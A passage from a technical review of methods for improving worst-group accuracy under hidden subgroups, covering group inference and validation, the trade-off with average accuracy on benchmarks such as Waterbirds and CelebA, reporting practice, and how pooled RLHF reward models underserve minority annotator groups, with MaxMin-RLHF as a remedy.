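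MARLA lost at most 2.2 points without group labels, while Just Train Twice lost up to 33. On the last four datasets, the complete-knowledge figures for Just Train Twice come from its original publication and those without knowledge match Yang and colleagues' benchmark, so differences in tuning may explain part of the drop. The comparison on GRACE is cleaner because Gourabathina and colleagues ran both versions. There, Just Train Twice fell from just below ERM to 26 points below it.

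With partial knowledge, results depended somewhat on which attribute was known. On CivilComments, group DRO reached 66.7% when the known identity was Black, 62.9% when it was LGBTQ and 63.3% when it was Muslim. ERM reached 48.0% in this test. MARLA scored between 65.2% and 66.8% and had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of the nine partial-knowledge settings.

Some of the partial-knowledge results on GRACE are hard to explain by selection. Learning from Failure scored 91.3% with no knowledge but 39.7% when age was known. The test groups combined age and sex, so a model with at least 91.3% accuracy on all of them also has at least 91.3% on every age group. Selection by age should have favored that model if it was among the candidates, so the drop probably reflects a difference in training or in the settings tried.

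EVaLS also did much worse in this study than in its own paper, scoring 80.7% on Waterbirds and 58.3% on CelebA. Gourabathina and colleagues say they used worst-class accuracy as the selection rule for all methods, so they may not have used the inferred environments that EVaLS depends on. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer should test EVaLS on their own data before relying on it.

### Checking that a group is real

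The inferred groups may be meaningless even if the validation score is good. One check is to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and see whether the same examples end up together. If two runs each mark 260 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, about 14 images would be in both sets by chance. A much larger overlap suggests a real pattern, though that pattern could be wrong labels.

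Loss on new data is a stricter test. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate everywhere and a developer divides 1,000 examples at random into 50 groups of 20. The worst group will have an error rate of about 27% on average by chance, but its error rate on new examples will be about 10%. The developer should therefore fit the groups on one set of data and measure the loss on another.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, did this for medical images. They used DOMINO, the clustering tool AGRO starts from, but left out the class labels. They fitted 15 groups on validation images and measured accuracy on test images. To allow for differences between seeds, they gave each image its group's accuracy in every run and averaged these values across runs.

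They first planted two artefacts in chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, so that they knew the right answer. Each appeared more often on X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and the researchers treated the lines as known and the tag as hidden. Comparing images with and without lines missed the larger gap in accuracy that the tag caused. Comparing the inferred groups revealed that gap without labels for either artefact.

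DOMINO has a setting for how much the model's predictions count compared with the image's features. Bissoto and colleagues raised it to find larger gaps in accuracy, and stopped just before the groups became much less uniform in their known attributes. This method needs some recorded attributes, but not the hidden one.

On real skin-lesion photographs, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. It must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. This failure is important, but the clustering may have helped to create the group. The clustering used the classifier's predictions as an input, so it could group images that the classifier called malignant. If the classifier had called all 738 lesions malignant, its accuracy on them would be 2.3%, even if they had nothing else in common. However, the researchers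 found that their groups matched visible features such as colour and size well, which is some evidence that the groups reflected more than the predictions.

### Audits on groups the method has not used

Li and colleagues test ROME on different groups from the ones it learns. They define the test groups by combinations of recorded attributes and never give them to the model as group labels, so a method can't score well just by doing well on groups it made itself. They suggest choosing the number of groups with the information criteria AIC or BIC, but this doesn't offer the same protection. These criteria favour a close fit to the data and penalise extra parameters, and a better fit may not improve results for the worst group.

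An audit can also reveal harm to a group that nobody tried to protect. In Paranjape and colleagues' MultiNLI experiments, group DRO with negation labels raised accuracy on contradictions with a negation word from 75.8% to 84.2%. On entailments whose two sentences share many words, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 43.1% with group DRO but rose to 51.8% with AGRO. An audit can use other datasets for the same task too. Across several such datasets, models trained with GEORGE's and EIIL's groups did worse than ERM on average, while those trained with AGRO's groups did better.

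An audit covers only recorded attributes. In the chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues found groups with less than 60% accuracy that did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, so an audit by those attributes could have missed them.

Where the data came from can also shape a cluster. Two hospitals that code the same illness differently could produce two clusters of patients with no medical difference between them. Such a cluster may still matter for a classifier, because a model that fails on one hospital's records needs fixing, but it would be a mistake to treat the cluster as a type of patient. Long (2026), in a review of clustering in healthcare published in *PLOS Digital Health*, warns that the data source can shape clusters in insurance claims and electronic health records, and proposes a five-layer framework for validating clusters and a reporting standard called CREST.

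### What people can recognise

Human inspection can show what the members of a group have in common. Paranjape and colleagues tested 15 of AGRO's groups, five from each of three datasets. They showed people four members of a group and two further examples, only one of which belonged to it, and asked them to pick the member. People were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming that they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the member, they recognised it in about 40% of cases.

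The annotators' Fleiss kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78. That is too high for 70% accuracy with independent mistakes, so the annotators must often have picked the same wrong example. They apparently saw a shared feature, but not always the one that defined the group.

In a second task, the annotators edited the chosen example to try to change the model's prediction. They added words such as "only" and "solely" for one group of sentence pairs, and swapped in words with the opposite meaning for another. These edits are more useful than a description of the group because a developer can run the model on the edited sentence and see whether the suspected feature affects the prediction.

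### When the minority group itself changes

All these checks are weaker if new members of the minority group differ from those in the data. Group DRO is designed to handle changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that the training examples represent their group well. The 56 training examples of waterbirds on land may be too few for that, since new images from the same group could show other species or other kinds of forest.

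*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) created such changes in standard benchmarks, in some cases only by dividing the data differently between training and testing. It reports that existing robust methods consistently failed in these tests. Validation data with the same narrow range as the training data would not reveal the problem, even with perfect group labels.

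Their method extends group DRO by letting the examples within each group move a limited distance in the network's feature space, which reweighting alone could not do. The allowed distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, like the group-size term in group DRO, so it is largest for the smallest groups. The method performed well in the new tests, but it needs group labels and adds another setting to choose, the overall size of the allowed movement.

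### Warning signs

Several of the signs below have more than one possible cause, so the table gives the likeliest ones to check first.

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The selected model has unusually low average accuracy | The selection rule is following a noisy or mislabelled group |
| The lowest group accuracy keeps falling as the number of groups rises | The groups are too small to measure reliably |
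| All inferred environments have nearly the same accuracy | They contain similar shares of the hidden group, or the model is already robust |
| A group's high loss disappears on new data | The search has overfitted to chance errors |
| Group members change greatly between seeds | The groups are weakly separated, or the method depends on its starting point |
| Nearly all members of a failing group have the same predicted class | The clustering is following the model's predictions |
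| Many members seem to belong to another class | Their class labels are wrong |
| A group matches one hospital, device or coding system | The clustering reflects where the data came from |
| Inferred groups improve but outside groups do not | The groups follow the wrong attribute |
| Validation results are good but the minority group fails at a new site | The minority group there differs from the one in the data |

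## What robustness costs in average accuracy

A model that does better on its worst group often has a lower average accuracy. Like the average loss, average accuracy is a sum over groups weighted by their shares of the data:

average accuracy = Σ over g of (n_g/n) · (accuracy on g)

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images in the Waterbirds dataset, so raising accuracy on them by 25 points adds only 0.3 points to an average weighted by training shares. If the average still falls, accuracy must have dropped on other groups.

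On CelebA, the classification tree of Garg and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy 45.8 points higher than ERM's and an average accuracy 7.3 points lower. If blond men are the worst group for both models, their gain raised the average by 0.4 points, so the other groups lowered it by 7.7 points. Blond women account for at most 2 of those points, because they make up 14% of the photographs and the tree is at least 86.1% accurate on them. The rest came from dark-haired people misclassified as blond.

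### Two ways to average on Waterbirds

In the Waterbirds test set, half of the images in each class have a land background and half have a water background, so waterbirds on land make up about 11% of the test images, compared with 1.2% of the training images. Some researchers report the plain average over the test images. Others weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, to estimate accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups.

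This choice can reverse a conclusion. The table compares two invented models, with all figures in per cent.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on both majority groups | 99 | 93 |
| Accuracy on landbirds on water | 75 | 90 |
| Accuracy on waterbirds on land | 65 | 90 |
| Average with training shares | 97.7 | 92.8 |
| Plain average over the test images | 85.9 | 91.5 |

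With training shares, robustness costs about 5 points. With the plain average, it adds almost 6.

The next table gives published results as percentages. The "Study" column names the method each paper introduced. Ghosal and Li, Garg et al., and Gourabathina et al. used ResNet-50 for their own methods, while Paranjape et al. used BEIT, a larger pretrained image network.

| Study | Method | Group labels used | Worst group | Average | Weights in the average |
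|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-DRO | ERM | None | 63.2 | 97.3 | Training shares |
| PG-DRO | PG-DRO | Validation | 91.0 | 92.5 | Unclear |
| PG-DRO | Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7 | 92.4 | Unclear |
| Tree | Classification tree | None | 88.0 | 92.8 | Probably plain |
| MARLA | ERM | None | 69.1 | 84.1 | Almost certainly plain |
| MARLA | MARLA | None | 90.1 | 93.7 | Almost certainly plain |
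| AGRO | ERM | None | 90.2 | 97.8 | Plain |
| AGRO | AGRO | Known worst group, for one setting | 96.2 | 97.7 | Plain |
| AGRO | Group DRO | Training and validation | 97.7 | 96.3 | Plain |

Most of the entries in the last column follow from arithmetic. If a model is 63.2% accurate on a group that makes up 11% of the test images, its errors on that group alone lower the plain average by 4.1 points. That average could not exceed 95.9%, so the published 97.3% must weight the groups by their shares of the training data.

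The opposite argument applies to ERM in the MARLA study. Its 84.1% average is far more likely to be a plain average than one weighted by training shares. If it were weighted, the model would have been less than 85% accurate on the majority groups, the groups that a background shortcut helps.

Garg and colleagues appear to report a plain average for the tree. In its first round of training, when the model relies heavily on backgrounds, they report 59.9% average accuracy, which would be much higher if the groups were weighted by their shares of the training data. Their main comparison nevertheless compares the tree's 92.8% with an ERM average of 97.3% from earlier work, which must be weighted that way. The apparent loss of 4.5 points therefore mixes two kinds of average.

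In the MARLA study, where both averages are on the same scale, the average rose by 9.6 points. AGRO raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 6 points and left the average almost unchanged. However, the AGRO figures appear to come from the 1,199 validation images rather than the test set. The accuracies of 90.23% for ERM, 96.24% for AGRO and 97.74% for group DRO match 120, 128 and 130 correct out of the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set. If so, AGRO classified eight more of these images correctly than ERM, and group DRO classified two more than AGRO.

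AGRO also used some group knowledge. Paranjape and colleagues describe the method as fully unsupervised, but according to their appendix, they used accuracy on the known worst group to tune the fraction of data that gets extra weight.

### When a cost is unavoidable

On some datasets, no classifier can maximize both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. In an example adapted from Garg and colleagues, each data point has a label of +1 or −1 and two features with independent noise of variance one. The true feature's mean equals the label. The spurious feature's mean is +2 or −2, and its sign matches the label for 95% of examples. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the two features.

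The best rule for the majority weights each feature by the size of its mean, so the spurious feature counts twice as much as the true one. In the formulas below, Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x:

- majority accuracy: Φ((1 + 4)/√5) = Φ(2.24) = 98.7%
- minority accuracy: Φ((1 − 4)/√5) = Φ(−1.34) = 9.0%
- average accuracy: 0.95 × 98.7 + 0.05 × 9.0 = 94.2%

A rule that uses only the true feature is 84.1% accurate on each group. No other linear rule does better on its worst group, so achieving the best worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy by about 10 points here.

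Whether that is a loss in practice depends on how common the minority is where the model will be used. If a is the accuracy lost on the majority and b the accuracy gained on the minority, the robust rule has the higher average once the minority share exceeds

a / (a + b) = 14.6 / (14.6 + 75.1) = 16%

There are also rules in between. In the table, the weight on the spurious feature varies while the weight on the true feature stays at 1. The last three columns give average accuracy when the minority makes up 5%, 10% or 30% of the data. All accuracies are percentages.

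| Weight on the spurious feature | Majority | Minority | Average, 5% minority | Average, 10% minority | Average, 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 94.2 | 89.8 | 71.8 |
| 1 | 98.3 | 24.0 | 94.6 | 90.9 | 76.0 |
| 0.5 | 96.3 | 50.0 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 82.4 |
| 0.25 | 92.7 | 68.6 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 85.5 |
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

The first improvements in minority accuracy barely reduce average accuracy. When the minority share is 5%, cutting the weight from 2 to 0.5 raises minority accuracy by 41 points and lowers average accuracy by 0.2 points. Cutting it from 0.25 to 0 adds another 15.5 points for the minority but lowers average accuracy by 7.4 points. A developer who can accept slightly less than the best possible worst-group accuracy may avoid most of the loss in average accuracy.

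The conflict nearly disappears if the true feature is strong enough. With a mean of ±3 instead of ±1, the true feature alone gives 99.9% accuracy on both groups. Weighting both features by their means gives an average of 99.6%, so the robust rule has the higher average accuracy even with a 5% minority. One model can then do well on every group, and a large drop in average accuracy would point to a problem with training rather than a real trade-off.

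### Measured costs on CelebA

Results on CelebA are easier to interpret than those on Waterbirds because CelebA's test set has roughly the same mix of groups as its training set. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Garg and colleagues took all the figures in the "Tree" study from earlier papers, except those for the tree itself.

| Study | Method | Group labels used | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
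| Tree | ERM | None | 40.3 | 95.7 |
| Tree | GEORGE | None | 53.7 | 94.6 |
| Tree | Just Train Twice | Validation | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Tree | ExMap | None | 84.4 | 91.8 |
| Tree | Classification tree | None | 86.1 | 88.4 |
| Tree | Deep feature reweighting | Validation, also for training | 86.9 | 91.1 |
| Tree | Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| PG-DRO | PG-DRO | Validation | 90.0 | 92.2 |
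| MARLA | ERM | None | 57.6 | 95.0 |
| MARLA | MARLA | None | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| AGRO | ERM, BEIT | None | 39.6 | 95.5 |
| AGRO | AGRO, BEIT | Known worst group, for one setting | 69.2 | 95.6 |
| AGRO | Group DRO, BEIT | Training and validation | 86.8 | 94.0 |

Group DRO beats the tree on both measures, so robustness alone doesn't explain the tree's low average. The way the tree samples its data may be partly responsible. On CelebA, every node contributes only as many photographs per epoch as the smallest node contains, so small nodes of difficult examples have as much influence as the node that holds most of the dark-haired people.

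Blond men make up 0.9% of the photographs. If they are the worst group in every case, then by the break-even formula group DRO would have a higher average accuracy than ERM once their share reached about 6%, and the tree would once it reached about 14%.

Gourabathina and colleagues report the most favourable trade-off. MARLA raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points over their own ERM model and left the average essentially unchanged. If other researchers can reproduce this, most of the drop in average accuracy that other methods show at about 83% worst-group accuracy is avoidable. Raising worst-group accuracy further may still lower the average, as in the two-feature example. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 6.5 points higher than MARLA's, but its average is 2.4 points lower.

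### Published figures that disagree

The measured tradeoff between average and worst-group accuracy depends on the ERM baseline, which differs between studies. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 40.3% in the tree study, 47.2% in the PG-DRO study and 57.6% in the MARLA study, although its average accuracies differ by less than a point. A method with 82.8% worst-group accuracy could therefore appear to gain from 25 to 43 points.

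The figures for EIIL on Waterbirds also conflict. Garg and colleagues list 87.3% worst-group and 93.1% average accuracy and credit both to EIIL's own paper, but the worst-group figure in that paper is 78.7%. Ghosal and Li list 78.7% worst-group and 96.9% average accuracy.

On CelebA, deep feature reweighting has an average accuracy of 91.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% in the tree study. In the MARLA study, where it has no group knowledge, its average is higher, at 93.6%, but its worst-group accuracy is lower, at 73.7%. A plausible cause is that the method stays closer to ERM when it has no group labels from the validation set. Just Train Twice also has a higher average without group labels for tuning (95.9%) than with them (88.0%).

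A discrepancy in the AGRO study could change its conclusion for MultiNLI. Paranjape and colleagues report 75.8% worst-group accuracy for ERM in their main comparison but 84.8% in their appendix, with the same text network, DeBERTa, and nearly the same training settings. ERM's average accuracy is 87.0% in both places. AGRO's worst-group accuracy is 82.3%, clearly better than the first ERM figure but worse than the second.

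### Text, X-rays and hospital records

The next table compares each method with ERM from the same study. PG-DRO used group labels from the validation set, and the MARLA results used none. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Method | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, method | Average, ERM | Average, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | PG-DRO | 66.4 | 78.9 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| MultiNLI | MARLA | 66.4 | 69.7 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
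| CivilComments | PG-DRO | 58.4 | 73.6 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| CivilComments | MARLA | 63.2 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 91.4 |
| CheXpert | MARLA | 41.7 | 75.3 | 88.6 | 79.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | MARLA | 72.1 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| GRACE | MARLA | 93.3 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 95.8 |

On MultiNLI, PG-DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. MARLA raised worst-group accuracy by only 3.3 points but did not lower average accuracy. These results are consistent with average accuracy falling further as worst-group accuracy improves, although the methods also used different amounts of group information.

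MARLA's apparent 6-point gain in average accuracy on CivilComments depends on an unusually low baseline. Gourabathina and colleagues report an ERM model with 92.3% average accuracy and 48.0% worst-group accuracy in their tests with partial group knowledge. MARLA's average accuracy is about a point lower than that model's, and its worst-group accuracy is more than 20 points higher.

Several methods lose a lot of average accuracy on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. MARLA lost 9 points. Retraining only the classifier on balanced classes, without looking for groups, gave 74.6% on the worst group and 79.3% on average. Deep feature reweighting gave 75.8% and 79.1%. Since all three had similar results, errors in group inference are unlikely to explain the loss. ERM can get a high average by favouring the common diagnosis, and correcting this produces more false alarms among the patients who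 make up most of the data.

The choice of groups can hide such a loss. For CivilComments, Paranjape and colleagues report accuracy on three groups, all made up of toxic comments. A model that labeled every comment toxic would score 100% on each group, although only about one comment in nine is toxic. Group DRO reached 72% to 84% on these groups. Errors on non-toxic comments lower only the average accuracy, which was 82.0% for group DRO and 92.9% for ERM.

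### Losses that come from the wrong groups

Some methods lose average accuracy without helping the worst group. In the AGRO study, GEORGE's average accuracy on MultiNLI was 58.4%, compared with 87.0% for ERM, and its accuracy on the known worst group was also 21.5 points lower. Most of that loss came from its poor choice of checkpoint. But even when the researchers used group labels to select both models, GEORGE was 1.2 points below ERM on average and 1.9 points below it on the worst group.

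On GRACE, the registry of heart patients, ERM had 95.1% average accuracy. Without group knowledge, Just Train Twice had 74.7%, EVaLS 60.9% and AFR, which reweights examples by loss and retrains the last layer, 58.5%. All three also did much worse than ERM on the worst group. ERM's worst-group accuracy was already 93.3%, so there was little hidden failure to correct, and the high-loss examples may have been mostly unusual or mislabelled patients.

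A developer who doesn't know whether a dataset contains a hidden group needs to know how much a method lowers average accuracy if it doesn't. Paranjape and colleagues provide some evidence from three tasks where nobody had identified the relevant groups. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on each task's own evaluation data.

| Task | ERM | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 92.9 | 87.1 | 66.4 | 92.0 |
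| Duplicate questions | 91.2 | 88.2 | 82.7 | 91.6 |
| Objects in photographs | 89.1 | 87.5 | 79.3 | 89.3 |

AGRO lost at most 0.9 points of average accuracy, while EIIL lost between 8 and 27. For the last two tasks, the researchers used the classes as EIIL's groups. These figures are therefore weak evidence about EIIL's search, but they show how much an unsuitable grouping can lower average accuracy.

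### Mixing the average loss with the worst-group loss

The most direct way to limit the drop in average accuracy is to keep the average loss in the training objective, as ROME-MoE does. Li and colleagues varied α, the weight on the worst-group loss, from 0 to 1 on three datasets. Worst-group error generally fell as α rose, but the improvement levelled off at modest values of α, while overall error stayed fairly stable. They recommend setting α between 0.05 and 0.1.

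The stable overall error could mean that the groups conflict little with each other, or that ROME's inferred groups are too similar. If every group contains nearly the same mixture of people, the worst-group loss is almost proportional to the average loss, and α makes little difference. A developer could distinguish these explanations by checking how far apart the group losses are during training.

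In the main results, robustness reduces average accuracy little or not at all. The table gives mean squared error, so lower is better. The version of ROME-MoE shown uses all features to assign people to groups.

| Dataset | Model | Overall error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school grades | Ordinary network, no sensitive attributes | 0.7368 | 0.8300 |
| Law school grades | Ordinary network, all attributes | 0.7196 | 0.8184 |
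| Law school grades | Mixture of experts, no worst-group term | 0.7209 | 0.8233 |
| Law school grades | ROME-MoE | 0.7200 | 0.8127 |
| Crime rates | Ordinary network, no sensitive attributes | 0.0235 | 0.0326 |
| Crime rates | Ordinary network, all attributes | 0.0205 | 0.0285 |
| Crime rates | Mixture of experts, no worst-group term | 0.0207 | 0.0286 |
| Crime rates | ROME-MoE | 0.0204 | 0.0271 |
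| Income | Ordinary network, no sensitive attributes | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| Income | Ordinary network, all attributes | 0.0044 | 0.0046 |
| Income | Mixture of experts, no worst-group term | 0.0047 | 0.0048 |
| Income | ROME-MoE | 0.0047 | 0.0049 |

ROME-MoE had lower errors than the network without sensitive attributes on every dataset, but its gate uses those attributes, so this comparison includes the benefit of extra information. The ordinary mixture of experts is a closer comparison. ROME-MoE's worst-group error was 1.3% lower than the ordinary mixture's on law school grades and 5% lower on crime rates, but slightly higher on income, where there was already hardly any gap between overall and worst-group error.

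The size of the benefit also depends on the groups in the audit. When Li and colleagues divided communities by their shares of Black and Hispanic residents, this version of ROME-MoE had a worst-group error of 0.0369, compared with 0.0381 for ARL. The version whose gate uses only sensitive attributes did worse than ARL, with an error of 0.0407.

### Milder reweighting

Group DRO prepares a model even for data that come entirely from the smallest group, but a developer may know that such an extreme mixture won't occur. Jo and colleagues' hierarchical version of group DRO sets a limit, ρ, on how far the group shares may move from those in the training data. Ignoring the changes that their method also allows within groups, setting ρ to 0 gives ERM and removing the limit gives group DRO.

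A limit based on expected group shares protects average accuracy under plausible changes in those shares, but it may still leave a small group with an unacceptable error rate. In the two-feature example, if the minority will never exceed 10% of the data, the best weight in the table for the spurious feature is 0.5. With a 10% minority, that weight gives an average accuracy of 91.7%, compared with 84.1% for ignoring the spurious feature completely. But it gives only 50% accuracy on the minority, which is no better than guessing.

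Jo and colleagues removed the limit in their experiments because standard benchmarks are designed for situations where future group shares aren't reliably known. A developer who sets a limit needs evidence for it, such as records of how the mix of patients has changed over several years.

AGRO has a similar setting, the fraction of the data that counts as the worst groups. As this fraction grows, more examples get extra weight and training becomes more like ERM. Paranjape and colleagues found that very small fractions also reduced worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, possibly because the single group that got extra weight contained noisy examples or outliers. Milder reweighting can therefore improve both average and worst-group accuracy when the inferred groups are unreliable.

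### Changing only the last layer

Retraining only the last layer keeps the features that ERM learned from all of the data. MARLA restricts the change further, to a few directions in the feature space, so the prediction for an image with no component in those directions stays the same. Its correction starts at zero, so the corrected model initially makes the same predictions as ERM.

The correction can have very few trainable parameters. On five of the seven datasets, fewer than 0.5% of the available directions captured over 95% of the weighted variation. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 0.5% is about ten directions. With two classes, a correction along ten directions has 20 trainable parameters, compared with 4,096 weights in the full last layer. Gourabathina and colleagues also tested retraining the whole classifier, and the restricted correction did better on all five datasets where they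 compared the two.

In a synthetic test, Gourabathina and colleagues created several minority groups that each needed correction in a different direction. Worst-group accuracy recovered fully only when the correction had at least as many directions as there were groups. Choosing directions by ordinary variation in the features, without giving extra weight to badly classified examples, gave no improvement.

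The existing features must also contain the information needed for the task. When Garg and colleagues kept a pretrained network frozen and trained only the tree's classification layers, worst-group accuracy was 42.3% on Waterbirds and 45.2% on CelebA, about half of what full training achieved. MARLA avoids this problem by first training the whole network on the task with ERM.

### Averaging with the ERM model

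A developer can also keep both models and average their outputs before choosing a class. If λ is the weight on the robust model, the combined output is

(1 − λ) · ERM output + λ · robust output

In the two-feature example, suppose the ordinary model gives the spurious feature a weight of 2 and the robust model gives it 0. Averaging the models equally gives it a weight of 1, and minority accuracy is only 24%. With λ = 0.75, the weight is 0.5, minority accuracy is 50%, and average accuracy with a 5% minority is 94.0%. An equal average of the models therefore does not put accuracy halfway between theirs, so λ needs tuning.

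Averaging requires no new training, so a developer can test many values of λ with little compute. But it can't fix a model trained on the wrong groups. If the "robust" model is worse than ERM on every group, averaging it with ERM will usually make the result worse.

### Starting from a stronger network

Better pretraining can improve both average and worst-group accuracy without changing the training objective. With ERM on MultiNLI, Paranjape and colleagues measured 82.8% average and 65.9% worst-group accuracy for BERT. RoBERTa, a later network of similar size that was pretrained for longer and with larger batches, reached 87.0% and 77.3%. This worst-group gain is almost as large as PG-DRO's gain with BERT, and the average rose instead of falling.

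The benefit depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified 52.6% of waterbirds on land with ViT, another pretrained image network, and 90.2% with BEIT. On CelebA, however, ERM with BEIT correctly classified only 39.6% of blond men. Comparing a robust method on a new network with ERM on an old one would attribute improvements from pretraining to the method.

### How to report the trade-off

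The most useful report gives the accuracy and size of every group, because readers can then calculate the average for any mix of groups. For Waterbirds, it should state whether the average is weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, and preferably give the average both with and without that weighting. The groups should cover every class, so that readers can see extra false alarms as well as missed cases.

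The ERM baseline should use the same network, data split and selection rule as the robust model, with a comparable amount of tuning. Both models should also be trained several times. On GRACE, MARLA's average accuracy was 0.7 points higher than ERM's, but its standard deviation across runs was 1.3 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

One pair of accuracies also describes only one setting. Plotting worst-group accuracy against average accuracy for several values of α, ρ or λ would show whether most of the loss in average accuracy comes from gaining the last few points of worst-group accuracy. The developer can discard any setting that is worse than another on both measures. To choose among the rest, the developer needs an estimate of future group shares and a minimum acceptable accuracy for each group.

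The break-even share is the minority share above which the robust model has the higher average accuracy. In the invented Waterbirds comparison, it is about 26% of the images, because the robust model loses 6 points on the majority and gains about 17 on the minority. A hospital that expects a minority share of 5% would lose average accuracy by choosing a model with the same gains and losses. The hospital might still choose that model if the ordinary model's errors on minority patients were too dangerous to accept.

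## Hidden groups in the training of language models

One classifier can in principle be right about every group, because a waterbird on land is still a waterbird. But when the groups are people who want different answers from a language model, there may be no answer that suits them all. Developers often tune these models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The hidden groups are sets of annotators with different preferences.

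### Why one reward model favours the majority

A reward model gives each answer a score r. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose 80% of annotators choose A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose B nine times out of ten. Together they choose A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. A single reward model fitted to all their choices learns this 74%, which corresponds to scoring A 1.05 higher than B.

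The next stage exaggerates the difference. RLHF maximises the reward r minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1.05 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 35,000, so the minority would almost never get the answer it prefers.

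The learned 74% is 16 points away from the majority's true rate of 90% and 64 points away from the minority's 10%. With two groups, this error is always the difference between their rates, here 80 points, multiplied by one minus the group's share. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a similar result for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. The pooled model's parameters differ from those of a group with share η by at least

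ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where D limits the size of the features and ε measures how far the group's preferences stand out from the others'. They derive from this a lower bound on how much the group loses when the language model trains on the pooled reward. More data of the same kind would not remove the loss.

The argument depends on the reward model having no information about whose choice it is predicting. Even with a better objective, if two groups want opposite answers, a single model that ignores who is asking must sometimes disappoint at least one of them.

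### Several comparisons from one annotator

An annotator usually makes several comparisons, and each gives evidence about which group the annotator belongs to. Suppose two groups are equally large, and one prefers detailed answers 75% of the time and the other 25%. After one comparison, an annotator who chose the detailed answer has a 75% probability of belonging to the first group. If an annotator chooses it in eight comparisons out of ten, the odds are 3⁸ to 3², or 729 to 1. Soft and hard assignment are then almost the same, so the choice between them matters mainly for annotators with few comparisons or mixed tastes.

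Real choices can be less informative. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 annotators, where a person's scores for identical answers to the same prompt differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers searched for such inconsistencies, so the number doesn't show how common they are. Comparisons also reveal little if both answers express similar values. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), this made it hard for standard methods to learn several kinds of values from PRISM.

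### MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF learns one reward model per group and then trains a single language model for the worst-served group:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
3. Refit each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they converge.
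4. Measure the average reward of the language model's answers under each reward model.
5. Update the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, while a penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

Steps 2 and 3 are an E-step and an M-step with hard assignment. Step 5 puts all the weight on one group at a time, whereas group DRO moves its weights gradually. *MPO* (2025) lists unstable training and the resources needed for several reward models among the method's practical limitations.

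Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small early language model, by having it write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. This was a fairly easy test, because the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment.

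The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 in place of human annotators. It had three pairs of groups, with 30 simulated users per group for training and 10 for testing. With equal groups, the reward models sorted every user correctly after four rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the group sizes for a single reward model. With equal groups, it predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. They report that total accuracy fell from 68.6% to 56.8%, but their total counts both groups equally. Weighted by the 10 to 1 mixture, it would be 68.9%, about the same as with equal groups, which would hide the failure on the minority.

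The next table shows the percentage of times GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's when judging by each group's preferences. Group B is the minority in the last column.

| Pair | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| 1 | B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 | A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| 2 | B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
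| 3 | A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| 3 | B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

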